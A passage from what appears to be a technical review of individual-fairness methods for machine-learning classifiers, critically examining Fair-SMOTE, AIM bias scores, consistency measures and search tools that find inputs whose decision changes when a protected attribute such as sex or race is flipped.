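2. Add synthetic records to the smaller subgroups until all four are the same size. Each synthetic record combines values from a real record and two of its nearest neighbours.
3. Train a logistic regression model on the enlarged dataset and use it to predict the label of every record.
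4. Change only the protected attribute of each record, for instance from female to male, and predict again.
5. Delete every record whose prediction changed, then train the final model on the rest.

Step 4 is an attribute flip, which tests the model's behaviour without using comparators. Chakraborty and colleagues found that flipping sex made 11% of the records in Adult fail, and flipping race made 3% fail. In the COMPAS data on defendants, the rates were 18% for sex and 8% for race. The highest rate was 19%, for age in Bank Marketing, a dataset about a Portuguese bank's customers. The other datasets ranged from 4% to 17%.

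The test compares two predictions from a model trained on all the records. It doesn't check a record's own label, although Chakraborty and colleagues call the labels of records that fail biased. A woman whom the bank unfairly refused will pass if the model would approve her both as a woman and as a man, and a woman whom the bank rightly refused may fail because the model's prediction changes with her sex.

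Logistic regression adds up a score for each person and predicts approval if the total is above zero. In the standard version, being male adds the same amount to every man's score. Suppose that amount is 0.4. A woman with a score of −0.3 would have 0.1 as a man, so her prediction changes and the method deletes her record. A woman with a score of −2 would have −1.6 as a man, so her record stays. Sex affects both women's scores equally, but only the first woman is close enough to the cut-off for it to change her prediction. The deleted records are therefore borderline cases, including those of men whose prediction would change from approval to refusal if they were women.

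Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues separated the deletion step from the rest of Fair-SMOTE and tested it on ten datasets with five kinds of model. Their results fit this explanation, because they deleted the largest share of records after adding synthetic ones based on people near the cut-off. On COMPAS, testing sex and race together, they deleted 22% of the original records without balancing, 11% of the enlarged dataset after Fair-SMOTE's usual balancing, and 47% after one of the methods that favoured borderline cases. If failing the test revealed a biased label, the share should not depend so heavily on which synthetic records they had added first.

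Deletion on its own made models fairer. In 75 comparisons with an untouched dataset, it narrowed the gap in favourable predictions between groups 41 times and widened it 4 times, with the rest tied. Accuracy improved 4 times and fell 20 times. After Fair-SMOTE's balancing step, however, deletion brought no general benefit. The full method ranked below balancing alone on both fairness measures that Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues used to rank methods.

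So most of Fair-SMOTE's success probably comes from balancing. With logistic regression on Adult, the full method reduced the gap in favourable predictions between men and women from 0.21 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 83% to 73%. The model correctly identified 71% of high earners, up from 42%. These large effects don't show that the deleted 11% of records had wrong or prejudiced labels.

### How AIM scores a record

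AIM, the 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, takes a record's own label into account and returns the similar people in the other group used to calculate each score. The calculation has four stages.

The first is a comparability graph, a network that links each pair of records the method treats as comparable. Liu and colleagues rescale numerical features to between 0 and 1, then link two records if no numerical feature differs by more than 0.1 and at most two categorical features differ. For example, if incomes in a dataset range from zero to $200,000, the incomes of two linked people can differ by up to $20,000. Users can change both limits.

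The second stage uses a random walk to turn links into similarities. The walk starts at one record and, at each step, either follows a random link or returns to the start. Records it visits more often count as more similar to the starting record. Two people without a direct link can still have some similarity if a third person is comparable to both. In the experiments, the walk had a 90% chance of returning at each step, so each additional link in a chain reduced the similarity about tenfold, and most of the similarity came from direct links.

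The third stage gives each record a credibility score, which measures how typical its label is within its own group:

credibility = similarity to same-group records with the same label ÷ similarity to all same-group records

The numerator and denominator are each totals over many records. A man's approval has high credibility if the bank approved nearly all the men who resemble him, and low credibility if it refused most of them, because his approval may then have been a fluke.

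The last stage is the bias score. It looks only at the other group and weights each person there by similarity multiplied by credibility:

bias = weight of other-group records with the opposite label ÷ weight of all other-group records

Suppose a bank refused a woman and the data contain three men similar to her.

| Man | Similarity | Bank's decision | Credibility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
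| A | 0.5 | Approved | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | Approved | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | Refused | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The approved men have a combined weight of 0.69 out of 0.75, so the woman's bias score is 0.69 / 0.75 = 0.92. Man A contributes 0.60 of this and man B contributes 0.32. AIM can return both men as the explanation for her score, which is close to the evidence that Ben-David and colleagues want a flag to provide.

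Liu and colleagues give an example from the Adult dataset. A 32-year-old married woman with a bachelor's degree and a professional job in local government is labeled "below $50,000" and has a bias score of 0.996. The largest contribution to her score, 0.31, comes from a 29-year-old married man labeled "above $50,000". He has the same education and occupation and also works 45 hours a week, but in the private sector.

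The next two men contribute 0.51 between them, but they are weaker comparators because both had capital gains of 7,298, compared with her 5,013. AIM treats this difference as small because capital gains in the dataset span a much wider range. But Lenders's algorithm ranked capital gain as the second most important feature for predicting income in Adult. The explanation is useful because an auditor who sees the three men can reasonably ask whether the woman earned less for her work or just had less income from investments.

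### Prejudice or a typing error

Liu and colleagues introduced credibility so that accidents and errors in the data would not distort the scores. It gives less weight to a comparator with an unusual label. But the flagged record's bias score doesn't depend on the record's own credibility, so an error in that record can look exactly like discrimination.

A woman's record can get the same bias score whether a bank discriminated against her or a clerk entered its decision wrongly. Suppose two banks each approved 95 of 100 men who are all equally similar to a certain woman. The first bank refused her and every woman like her. The second approved her and every woman like her, but a clerk entered her approval as a refusal. At both banks, each approved man has a credibility of 0.95 and each refused man 0.05, so her bias score is 90.25 ÷ 90.5, or 0.997.

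The original nearest-neighbour test would distinguish the two cases because it also includes similar women. At the first bank, it would show a large difference in refusal rates between these women and similar men. At the second, it would not flag her, because the bank approved similar women at least as often as similar men. But the test would also miss a loan officer's prejudice against her in particular.

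AIM already calculates the refused woman's own credibility, which would distinguish the two banks. It is very high at the first bank, where every similar woman has the same label, and very low at the second. Reporting this credibility next to the bias score would help an auditor see whether the case belongs to a pattern. It wouldn't show what caused an isolated case, since a single act of prejudice and a single typing error can leave identical data. For those cases, someone has to check the original loan file or ask the officer.

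Weighting by credibility can even make false flags worse. In Lenders's example, where an employer made offers to 80% of equally capable men and women, a simple count of similar men gives each rejected woman a score of 0.80. AIM gives the men with offers a credibility of 0.8 and the others 0.2, which raises her score to 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or 0.94, although the employer ignored sex. The rejected men get the same score. AIM treats the majority result for similar people as correct and discounts the exceptions, but a process that involves real luck normally produces exceptions.

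Old decisions can also make scores misleading. Liu and colleagues note that data from ten years ago may be a poor standard for a new decision and suggest giving older records less weight. Otherwise, a bank that has tightened its lending rules for everyone would seem to discriminate against a recent applicant whose closest comparators applied under the old rules.

### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues measured how well AIM finds biased records by planting bias in artificial datasets. Each dataset had two groups drawn from the same distribution, and they planted bias only in the second. In some datasets they set a different boundary between favourable and unfavourable labels for that group, and in others they reversed the labels of a random 10% of its members. They then flagged every record in the second group with a score above 0.5. The flags agreed with the planted bias for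 between 97.0% and 99.8% of the records.

Two features of the test make this good result less impressive. If only 10% of records are biased, a method that flags nobody is 90% accurate, and one that is 97% accurate could have missed three in every ten biased records. The test also simulated individual bias by flipping labels at random, which is how one would simulate typing errors too. It therefore shows that AIM can find labels that don't match those of similar people in a clean reference group, but not that AIM can distinguish prejudice from error.

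A harder test would use labels that people had biased. A dataset by Lenders, built around a study in which people predicted students' grades, may help. It contains a fair and a biased version of each decision label, so researchers can check whether the records a method flags are the ones people judged unfairly.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted records with high AIM scores from COMPAS, retrained a model and measured its unfairness. Deleting these records reduced unfairness between groups and between individuals, while deleting the same number at random made no improvement.

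The comparison with random deletion may overstate AIM's benefit, because AIM's deletions all come from one subgroup. When unfavourable labels are in the majority, as they are in the researchers' version of COMPAS, AIM deletes only records with unfavourable labels from the disadvantaged group. This narrows the gap between groups even if the bias scores are worthless. In that version, 36.2% of the 1,161 people in the disadvantaged group by sex have the favourable label, compared with 49.2% in the other group. Deleting any 200 of the disadvantaged group's unfavourable records would raise its rate to 43.7% and cut the gap from 13 percentage points to 5.5. Liu and colleagues don't mention restricting the random deletions in this way. A fairer comparison would delete random records from the same subgroup and show how much the scores add.

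Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of AIM with methods that change how a model learns. One version deletes high-scoring records. The other keeps all the data and adds synthetic records, each made by mixing a low-scoring record with a similar one from the same group. The table gives results for neural networks on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. SenSR is a training method designed for individual fairness.

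| Method | Accuracy | Gap in error rates between men and women | Predictions unchanged when sex is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4% | 11.6 | 93.9% |
| AIM, deleting records | 83.7% | 7.3 | 98.2% |
| AIM, adding records | 84.4% | 7.6 | 98.7% |
| SenSR | 82.7% | 16.3 | 99.9% |

Both versions of AIM made the model fairer on both measures, and adding records barely reduced accuracy. SenSR did better on individual fairness but widened the gap between men and women. The gap varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.6 for ordinary training, so the improvement from 11.6 to about 7.5 is less certain than it looks.

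The last column measures individual fairness by flipping an attribute rather than comparing similar people, so it misses discrimination through proxies. AIM's improvement therefore means the model relied less on sex directly after the change to its training data. It doesn't show that the 32-year-old woman in local government, or anyone else with a high score, suffered discrimination.

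## Scoring disagreement with neighbours of any group

Situation testing and AIM compare a person with similar people in the other group. A simpler score ignores groups and measures how far a person's result is from the results of the people most like them. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced it as the consistency score:

consistency = 1 − average gap

A person's gap is the absolute difference between their own result and the average result of their k nearest neighbours. A favourable decision counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. The gap can also be computed from a model's probabilities.

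The formula printed in the 2013 paper mistakenly subtracts the sum of the neighbours' results instead of their average. A person approved along with all five neighbours would therefore have a gap of |1 − 5| ÷ 5, or 0.8, despite complete agreement. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) corrected this in *iFair*, calling it a minor bug.

### Applicant 2 again

In the seven-row loan table, the bank refused applicant 2. If distance is the average difference in income and wealth, this applicant's five nearest neighbours are applicants 7, 3, 6, 1 and 4, from nearest to farthest. The first row below uses the bank's decisions as labels, and the second uses invented model predictions.

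| | Applicant 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | Neighbours' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predicted chance of approval | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The first gap compares the bank's past decisions, and three of the five neighbours got a different decision from applicant 2. The second compares the model's predictions, which gave applicant 2 a chance only slightly below the neighbours' average. But if the bank approves everyone with a chance above 0.5, the gap in the model's decisions is 0.60 again. Raising applicant 2's chance by only 0.06, from 0.45 to 0.51, would cut that gap to 0.40.

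### One number for a whole dataset

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit, uses five neighbours by default and returns a single score for the dataset. A single score suits the original purpose, which was to compare Zemel and colleagues' training method with three others. An older version of the AIF360 code calculates each person's gap but returns only the average, so users can't see the gaps that could flag individual records.

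That code also searches for neighbours in a dataset that includes the person, so one of the five is normally the person themselves. Applicant 2's four nearest neighbours have an average label of 0.75, but including applicant 2 lowers the average to 0.60. Counting the person limits the gap to at most 0.8 and makes every dataset look slightly more consistent than it is. Another toolkit, fairdo, leaves the person out, so the two can give different consistency scores for the same data.

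The average can also be high because one outcome is rare. If a bank approves 2% of its applicants by lottery, nearly all applicants and their neighbours are refused, so the score is about 0.96. A lottery that approves half the applicants is equally arbitrary but scores about 0.50.

*Beyond Consistency* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2025) criticised the score. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) reports its concerns that averaging can hide unfairness to individuals and that the result is sensitive to the choice of distance. The later paper still uses the score because it is simple.

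Waller and colleagues start from each person's own consistency, which is 1 minus the gap. For yes/no results, this is the share of neighbours who got the same result as the person. Zhao and Ng describe two of their summary measures, both of which depend on a threshold such as 0.5:

- The **proportional consistency score** is the share of people whose own consistency reaches the threshold.
- **Balanced conditioned consistency** is the average consistency, but with everyone below the threshold counted as zero.

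Suppose two banks each have 1,000 applicants. At bank A, 500 applicants got the same decision as all five of their neighbours, and 500 got a different decision from one neighbour. At bank B, 875 got the same decision as all five, and 125 got a different decision from four.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Proportional consistency score | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Balanced conditioned consistency | 0.90 | 0.875 |

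The new measures show that bank B has a problem, but an auditor needs the individual values to identify the 125 people. PyPI's *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package* describes a dashboard by Waller and colleagues for examining single cases. Users choose a similarity measure, then inspect a person alongside their nearest neighbours and compare the decisions.

### Local predictive consistency

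Zhao and Ng's version, local predictive consistency, applies to a model's predictions. Instead of a fixed number of neighbours, it uses everyone within a set radius and gives closer people more weight. The calculation for one person is:

1. Give each neighbour a weight of e^(−γ × distance²), where a larger γ makes the weight fall faster with distance.
2. Multiply each neighbour's prediction by their weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight. This gives the reference prediction.
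3. Subtract the reference from the person's own prediction. The difference is the residual, and its size without the sign is the person's score.

Suppose an applicant has a 0.45 chance of approval and three neighbours have chances of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The reference is the neighbours' weighted average, 1.19 ÷ 2.0 = 0.595, so the residual is −0.145 and the score is 0.145. Zhao and Ng also count the applicant as a neighbour with a weight of 1, which would reduce the score to 0.097. Including the applicant has less effect when there are many neighbours.

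The minus sign shows that the model treated this applicant less favourably than the neighbours. The score omits the sign, but an auditor looking for people who were harmed should keep it.

The weighting hardly mattered in the main experiments. Zhao and Ng set γ to 0.001 and the radius to 5, so even a neighbour at the edge had a weight of 0.975. The radius was also wide enough to link more than 5% of all pairs in the Adult training data, which suggests that a typical person in the test set of about 9,300 had over 450 neighbours. A reference based on that many people is stable, but they are probably not all alike in the sense that individual fairness requires.

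### What a high or low score proves

Zhao and Ng prove that a model which satisfies the pairwise Lipschitz condition within the radius cannot produce large scores. The proof has three steps:

1. The weights, once divided by their total, add up to 1. The residual is therefore the weighted average of the differences between the person's prediction and each neighbour's.
2. The size of an average is never greater than the average of the sizes, so the score is at most the weighted average of the absolute differences.
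3. The Lipschitz condition limits each difference to L times the distance, and no neighbour is further away than the radius. The score is therefore at most L times the radius.

If L is 1 and the radius is 0.05, nobody can score above 0.05 while the condition holds. A score of 0.08 would mean that at least one pair violates it.

A low score doesn't prove that the condition holds, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an applicant has a 0.50 chance and four equally close neighbours, two with a chance of 0.20 and two with a chance of 0.80. The neighbours' average is 0.50, so the applicant's score is zero, but the applicant's chance differs from every neighbour's by 0.30. If each neighbour is 0.05 away and L is 1, all four pairs violate the condition.

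Lahoti and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging the absolute differences, which gives the applicant a score of 0.30, but this version can flag someone because their neighbours' predictions are erratic. Zhao and Ng accept the cancellation because they want to know whether the person's own prediction differs from their neighbours' predictions overall. Cancellation can't occur with yes/no decisions, since every neighbour who differs from a refused applicant was approved.

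### No neighbours, or different neighbours

A person with nobody else inside the radius scores exactly zero, because they are their own only neighbour and the reference equals their own prediction. Zhao and Ng warn that this zero shows a lack of evidence, not fairness. They found that 1.5% of people in Adult and 0.3% in COMPAS had no other neighbours. In WHAS, a small dataset about heart attack patients, it was 25% or 27%, depending on the type of model.

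Using a fixed number of neighbours instead of a radius guarantees everyone a score, but someone with an unusual record may be compared with people who are nothing like them.

The score also depends on who else is in the data. Suppose an applicant with a 0.45 chance has ten equally close neighbours whose chances average 0.55. The score is 0.10 if the applicant is left out of the average. The bank then adds records from another branch, including ten equally close people whose chances average 0.35. The neighbours' average falls to 0.45 and the score to zero, although the model treats the applicant the same as before. Zhao and Ng suggest using a fixed reference population when scoring new people one at a time. This makes scores comparable, but someone still has to justify the choice of population.

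### Experiments

Zhao and Ng also trained models with a penalty proportional to the average squared residual. The table gives results on Adult. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and for low earners. The last column shows the share of people whose score was above 0.005, a very strict limit. SenSeI is a later method related to SenSR, and iFlipper changes training labels to make similar people's labels agree.

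| Method | Balanced accuracy | Scores above 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| iFlipper, most consistent setting | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Penalty on differences between pairs | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Penalty on residuals | 73.7% | 18.1% |

The residual penalty was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than SenSeI at similar consistency, but it performed almost the same as the pairwise penalty. It had a clearer advantage on some other datasets, but Zhao and Ng don't claim that it always performs best.

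With the strongest penalty on Adult, the average score fell by 81%, from 0.075 to 0.014. The average difference between the predictions for two linked people fell by only 25%, from 0.26 to 0.20. Linked people could therefore still get very different predictions even when almost everyone was close to their local average.

On COMPAS, the strongest penalty reduced the average score almost to zero and raised Waller and colleagues' average consistency from 0.88 to 0.99. But the probability that the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 0.67 to 0.62 (guessing would give 0.50). The model probably became consistent partly by giving everyone similar predictions. A college that rejects every applicant, as in Fleisher's example, would get a perfect score.

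The two methods often disagree about individuals. Zhao and Ng ranked people by their own score and by Waller and colleagues' measure with five neighbours. For models trained without the penalty, the two rankings were weakly correlated on Adult (0.26) and almost uncorrelated on COMPAS (−0.04).

Zhao and Ng attribute much of this to cut-offs, because Waller and colleagues' measure uses yes/no decisions. Cut-offs don't explain one of Zhao and Ng's examples from Adult. The model gave this person a 0.04 chance of a high income, far below a cut-off of 0.5, but predicted high incomes for all five nearest neighbours. Waller and colleagues' measure was zero, the worst possible value, yet the person was at the bottom of Zhao and Ng's ranking of inconsistency. The person may have had no neighbours within the radius, which would have produced an automatic zero on Zhao and Ng's score.

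### Inconsistent or discriminatory

Zemel and colleagues measured discrimination separately from the consistency score, as the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. A method can do better on one measure and worse on the other. On artificial data, Lahoti and colleagues' method produced more consistent predictions than Zemel and colleagues' method, but its rates of favourable predictions differed more between groups.

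A loan officer who decides by mood will produce large gaps for men and women alike. The refused applicants have good reason to complain, but their sex did not affect the decisions. In the seven-row table, using three neighbours instead of five, applicants 2 and 7 have the largest gaps, at 0.67 each. Both are black, but the bank refused one and approved the other. Their scores give no reason to think that only one of them was a victim of discrimination.

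Discriminatory decisions can also get a perfect consistency score. Suppose a bank approves every man and refuses every woman, and the men and women differ so much in occupation and working hours that everyone's five nearest neighbours are of their own sex. Each person gets the same decision as their neighbours, so every gap is zero and the score is 1. Situation testing would compare each woman with the nearest men and find a difference of 100 percentage points, although the bank could object that those men were not similar enough.

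If men and women have similar records, the same policy does produce gaps, but who gets flagged depends on the proportion of women among applicants. When women are 10% of applicants, about 90% of a typical person's neighbours are approved men. A refused woman then has a gap of about 0.9 and an approved man a gap of about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 flags mostly women. When women are 90% of applicants, the two gaps swap, and the same threshold flags mostly the men who benefited from the policy.

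Keeping the signs of the differences helps here. In the first case, the women's results are on average 0.9 below their neighbours' and the men's are 0.1 above. In the second, the women's are 0.1 below and the men's 0.9 above. The gap between the sexes is 1.0 both times, which makes the policy detectable. Ben-David and colleagues likewise propose measuring how individual harm is distributed between parts of the population. The comparison fails, however, when everyone's neighbours are of their own sex, because the average difference is then zero for both sexes.

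In their experiments, Zhao and Ng removed the main directions in the data along which the groups' averages differed before measuring distances, so that people from different groups were more likely to be neighbours. This can reveal hidden discrimination, but it assumes that those differences shouldn't affect the decision. If the groups differ in income, for example, a lender could reasonably object that income affects whether people can repay.

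## Changing only the protected attribute and searching for inputs that change the output

When a method compares real people, someone can always object that they were not alike. Software testers avoid this objection by comparing an input with a copy in which only the protected attribute is flipped, as Fair-SMOTE does. If the model's decision changes, the input is an individual discriminatory instance.

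Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, give the usual definition. An input x is an individual discriminatory instance of a model if there is another possible input x′ such that:

1. x and x′ have the same value for every non-protected attribute.
2. They differ in at least one protected attribute.
3. The model gives them different labels.

Neither input in the pair has to appear in a dataset. Both count as discriminatory instances, so if the model refuses a woman and approves a man who is otherwise identical, the test flags both.

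The test doesn't need a measure of how similar two inputs are, because it compares only inputs that differ in nothing but the protected attribute. Under the Lipschitz condition, this amounts to setting the distance between those inputs to zero, so the model must give them the same output. The test doesn't limit how much the outputs can differ for other pairs. A model that approves a man earning $40,001 and refuses a woman earning $40,000 passes if it would also refuse a man earning $40,000. The test therefore works for yes/no decisions with a cut-off, unlike the Lipschitz condition.

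Changing the protected attribute reveals discrimination only if it moves the model's score across the cut-off. If the cut-off for approval is 0.5, a model that gives a man a score of 0.9 and an otherwise identical woman 0.6 passes the test because it approves both.

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, bring back a graded measure by also testing a version that lets the other attributes differ slightly. Any model with a cut-off on income fails this version, as it fails the Lipschitz condition, so they also allow a confidence threshold that excludes inputs about which the model is unsure.

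### Too many inputs to check

The definition covers every input a model could receive. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, counted the possible inputs for eight datasets. The counts ranged from 9.2 million, for data on law students, to 4.13 quadrillion, for a dataset called KDD, which has 19 features. A computer checking a million inputs a second would take about nine seconds for the law student data and 131 years for KDD.

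Themis, the 2017 tool by Galhotra and colleagues, picks inputs at random. This is a reasonable way to estimate how common discriminatory inputs are, but it finds them slowly when they are rare. If four inputs in 10,000 are discriminatory, a random sample of 2,500 will contain about one.

Two tools from 2018 searched more selectively, as Quan, Li and colleagues describe in *Dissecting Global Search* (2025). Aequitas starts with random exploration and then makes small changes to the discriminatory inputs it has found, since nearby inputs are often discriminatory too. Symbolic generation builds a small decision tree that approximates the model around one input, then follows each path through the tree to construct new test inputs.

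### A two-phase search, step by step

ADF (2020) uses gradients, which measure how much the model's output changes when each attribute changes slightly. Flipping a protected attribute usually changes a decision only near the cut-off, and gradients show which way the cut-off lies. EIDIG (2021) made the search faster, partly by reusing gradients from earlier steps. It has a global phase that searches different parts of the data for discriminatory inputs and a local phase that searches for more around each one. MAFT later adopted the same procedure.

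Global phase:

1. Divide the training records into clusters and take starting records, called seeds, from each cluster in turn.
2. Flip the protected attribute of the seed. If the label changes, save the seed as an instance and move to the next one.
3. Otherwise, choose the flipped copy whose output differs most from the seed's.
4. Calculate gradients for the seed and the copy. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, move that attribute one step in the direction that makes the model less confident of its current label. Return to step 2, up to ten times.

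Local phase:

5. Take an instance from the global phase and change one non-protected attribute by one step, up or down at random. Favour attributes that have little effect on the output.
6. If the result is still an instance, save it and continue from there. Otherwise, discard it and go back. Repeat up to 1,000 times.

Suppose a lending model uses sex, income and debts, with income and debts each in bands from 0 to 10. Its score is income minus debts minus 3.5, plus 2 for men, and it approves anyone with a score above zero. The seed is a woman with an income of 9 and debts of 1.

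| | Income | Debts | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| After move 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| After move 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| After move 3 | 6 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The model approves both the woman and her male copy until the third move, when it refuses only the woman. The global phase saves this input. The local phase might then raise income to 7, which gives scores of −0.5 for her and 1.5 for him, so this input is also discriminatory. If the search next lowers debts to 3, the model approves both, so the search returns to the previous input. If it then raises debts to 5, the scores are −1.5 and 0.5, which gives a third discriminatory input.

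### Searching without gradients

ADF and EIDIG need access to a model's internal calculations, which a bank or software company may not provide. MAFT needs only the model's output probabilities. It raises one attribute by a small amount and divides the resulting change in output by that amount. In the example, if the model turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic formula, the woman's chance of approval is 0.989 with an income of 9 and 0.996 with an income of 10. Her chance rises with income, so the search should lower her income to approach the cut-off.

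Wang and colleagues tested MAFT on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with up to 1,000 seeds and 1,000 local steps for each instance the global phase found. MAFT found nearly 15 times as many instances as Aequitas. It also found 8% more than ADF and 6% more than EIDIG, but these two differences were not statistically significant. Using estimates instead of real gradients therefore had little or no effect on how many instances it found.

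More recent work does not use gradients. Quan and colleagues found that, with the total fixed at 100,000 local steps, EIDIG produced 15,438 instances when it took 1,000 steps around each of 100 starting instances, and 24,834 when it took 200 steps around each of 500. They concluded that finding more starting instances matters more than taking more steps around each one.

The researchers' own tool, GRFT, creates 100 variants of each seed and scores them by how much the model's output changes when the protected attribute flips. It then combines and alters the attributes of the highest-scoring variants to make new ones. Once it finds discriminatory instances, it randomly changes their unprotected attributes to find more. The table shows how many discriminatory instances six tools found in the same neural network, trained on Adult with race as the protected attribute.

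| Tool | Search method | Instances found |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGA | Explanations to choose seeds, then breeding | 33 |
| Latent Imitator | A generator of realistic records | 17,848 |
| NeuronFair | Gradients of selected neurons | 37,366 |
| ADF | Gradients | 45,150 |
| EIDIG | Gradients, with some reused | 53,986 |
| GRFT | Breeding, then random changes | 400,136 |

GRFT was also much faster, averaging 68 seconds across all the original models, compared with more than three hours for EIDIG. Quan and colleagues write that GRFT found the most instances for every dataset and attribute, but their results include exceptions. On Bank Marketing, for example, EIDIG found 257,761 and GRFT found 138,389.

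### Using causes to guide the search

Du and Chen's CausalFT extends existing search tools. They noticed that a protected attribute often affects a model's output in combination with one other feature. In the Adult dataset, for instance, age interacts with marital status much more than with education.

CausalFT estimates a causal graph from the training data and picks the feature that the protected attribute affects most strongly and directly. The two inputs in a pair can differ in that feature as well as in the protected attribute, and the search changes only the remaining features. Some of these pairs don't meet the definition of an instance, so CausalFT looks for a real test record that differs from one of the inputs only in the protected attribute.

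In one case, the search paired a separated man with a married woman who matched him in everything else. The pair was invalid because marital status differed as well as sex. CausalFT then found a married man in the test data who matched the woman in every column except sex, and the model gave them different predictions. About 24% of the pairs were invalid at first, and CausalFT could repair about 81% of those.

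Du and Chen compared six search tools with and without CausalFT on eight datasets, four models and three measures. CausalFT gave better results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons and added at most about 270 seconds. The gains were often modest. On the Dutch dataset, for example, it raised NeuronFair's yield from 3,020 to 3,440 discriminatory instances per 10,000 generated inputs. Two of the three measures were gaps between groups among the generated inputs, so most of the 1,296 comparisons didn't measure how many such instances the tools found.

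### Proving that there are none

A search may find no discriminatory inputs even though some exist. Solvers, programs that determine whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once, can sometimes establish whether there are any. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) applies a solver to neural networks whose units are either on or off for each input. For any fixed set of "on" units, the score before the final cut-off is a linear formula, which a solver can handle.

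The first tool, PyCT, starts from an existing record and uses a solver to find values of the protected attribute that switch a neural network's units on or off. One example used a tiny network with two inputs, 0 and 5, the first of them protected. The solver found that changing the 0 to 6 would switch a unit, and this change also changed the decision.

The tool PyFair joins two copies of the neural network being tested. The copies share all the non-protected inputs but have separate protected ones, and PyFair searches for input values that make their outputs differ. If the solver rules out every possible pattern of active and inactive units without finding such values, the model has no discriminatory instances.

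PyCT found instances in 23 of 25 networks, and Fairify, an older solver-based tool, found them in 19. For four of the 23, all trained on Bank Marketing, Huang and colleagues had found no instances when they repeatedly sampled 100 records from the dataset and changed the protected attribute. The slowest successful search took ten hours.

Proving that a network had no discriminatory instances was harder than finding them. Huang and colleagues disconnected the protected attribute in five networks so that it could not affect the output. PyFair proved that two of the networks had no such instances and timed out after 30 minutes on the other three. An auditor with access to the weights could have seen immediately that all five would pass.

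### Measuring the share of possible inputs

Zhao and colleagues' tool, BoxQTE, goes further by calculating the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory instances. It works on tree ensembles, which add up points from many small decision trees. The trees' thresholds divide the possible inputs into boxes, and all inputs in the same box get the same total.

Their example is a loan model with three trees. It uses income from 0 to 1,000, five race codes and age from 0 to 100, and it approves anyone with a total above zero. Adding up the points gives these totals for people aged 50 or over:

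| Income | Race codes 0 and 1 | Race code 2 | Race codes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | −0.77, refused | −0.62, refused | 0.30, approved |
| 300 to below 600 | 0.25, approved | −0.62, refused | 0.30, approved |
| 600 or more | 1.30, approved | 0.43, approved | 0.43, approved |

The model approves everyone under 50. Changing race can therefore change the decision for anyone aged 50 or over with an income below 600, whatever their own race. This group covers 60% of the income range and 51 of the 101 ages, or about 30% of all possible inputs.

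Zhao and colleagues define the fairness measure as the share of possible inputs whose decision stays the same when the protected attribute changes. In this example, the measure is about 0.70.

Real models have too many boxes to list by hand. BoxQTE uses a solver to find pairs of boxes that match on the other attributes but get opposite decisions, then adds up the space they cover. In one experiment with 50-tree models, it finished each of the 25 tests in under ten minutes. If stopped early, it gives upper and lower limits for the measure. The work grows steeply with model size because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially.

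### The number found is not the amount of unfairness

One of Zhao and colleagues' models, trained on German Credit with age as the protected attribute, had a fairness measure of 0.9996, meaning that changing a person's age could change the decision for only 0.04% of possible inputs. BoxQTE produced 999,987 such inputs in 31.7 seconds. Four other tools each searched for an hour, and the most successful, ExpGA, found 1,930.

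The figure of 999,987 depends on how many inputs the researchers drew. BoxQTE located the region that contains all the instances and then took 1,000,000 random inputs from it, nearly all of them presumably distinct. A sample of ten million could have given a figure several times as large for the same model. The comparison with the other tools is also uneven, because BoxQTE uses the model's trees while the other tools use only its outputs.

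Results for other models confirm that the count is a poor guide.

| Model | Possible inputs that are instances | Instances reported |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 |
| COMPAS, sex | 1.46% | 8,118 |

Discriminatory instances are about 200 times as common in the Bank Marketing model as in the German Credit model, but the counts are almost the same. They are also more common in the COMPAS model than in the German Credit model. The COMPAS count is less than a hundredth of the German Credit count, however, because COMPAS has only six attributes and therefore far fewer possible inputs.

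In the lending example, a woman and a man get different decisions for 17 of the 121 combinations of income and debts, or 14%. If the bank adds three questions with ten possible answers each and the model ignores the answers, the number rises to 17,000 of 121,000 combinations. The share is still 14%, and the bank treats its applicants as before. All 17,000 differences arise because the model adds two points for men.

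The count also depends on the search tool. In Quan and colleagues' tests, six tools found between 33 and 400,136 instances in one network. ExpGA came last there but was the best of the four competing tools on the German Credit model. On a model of law students, two of those four found nothing in an hour, although 0.09% of possible inputs were instances.

Dividing by the number of inputs generated doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting ratio measures how good a tool is at finding discriminatory instances. Du and Chen report this ratio, and it rose from 0.302 to 0.344 on the Dutch dataset when they improved the search without changing the model.

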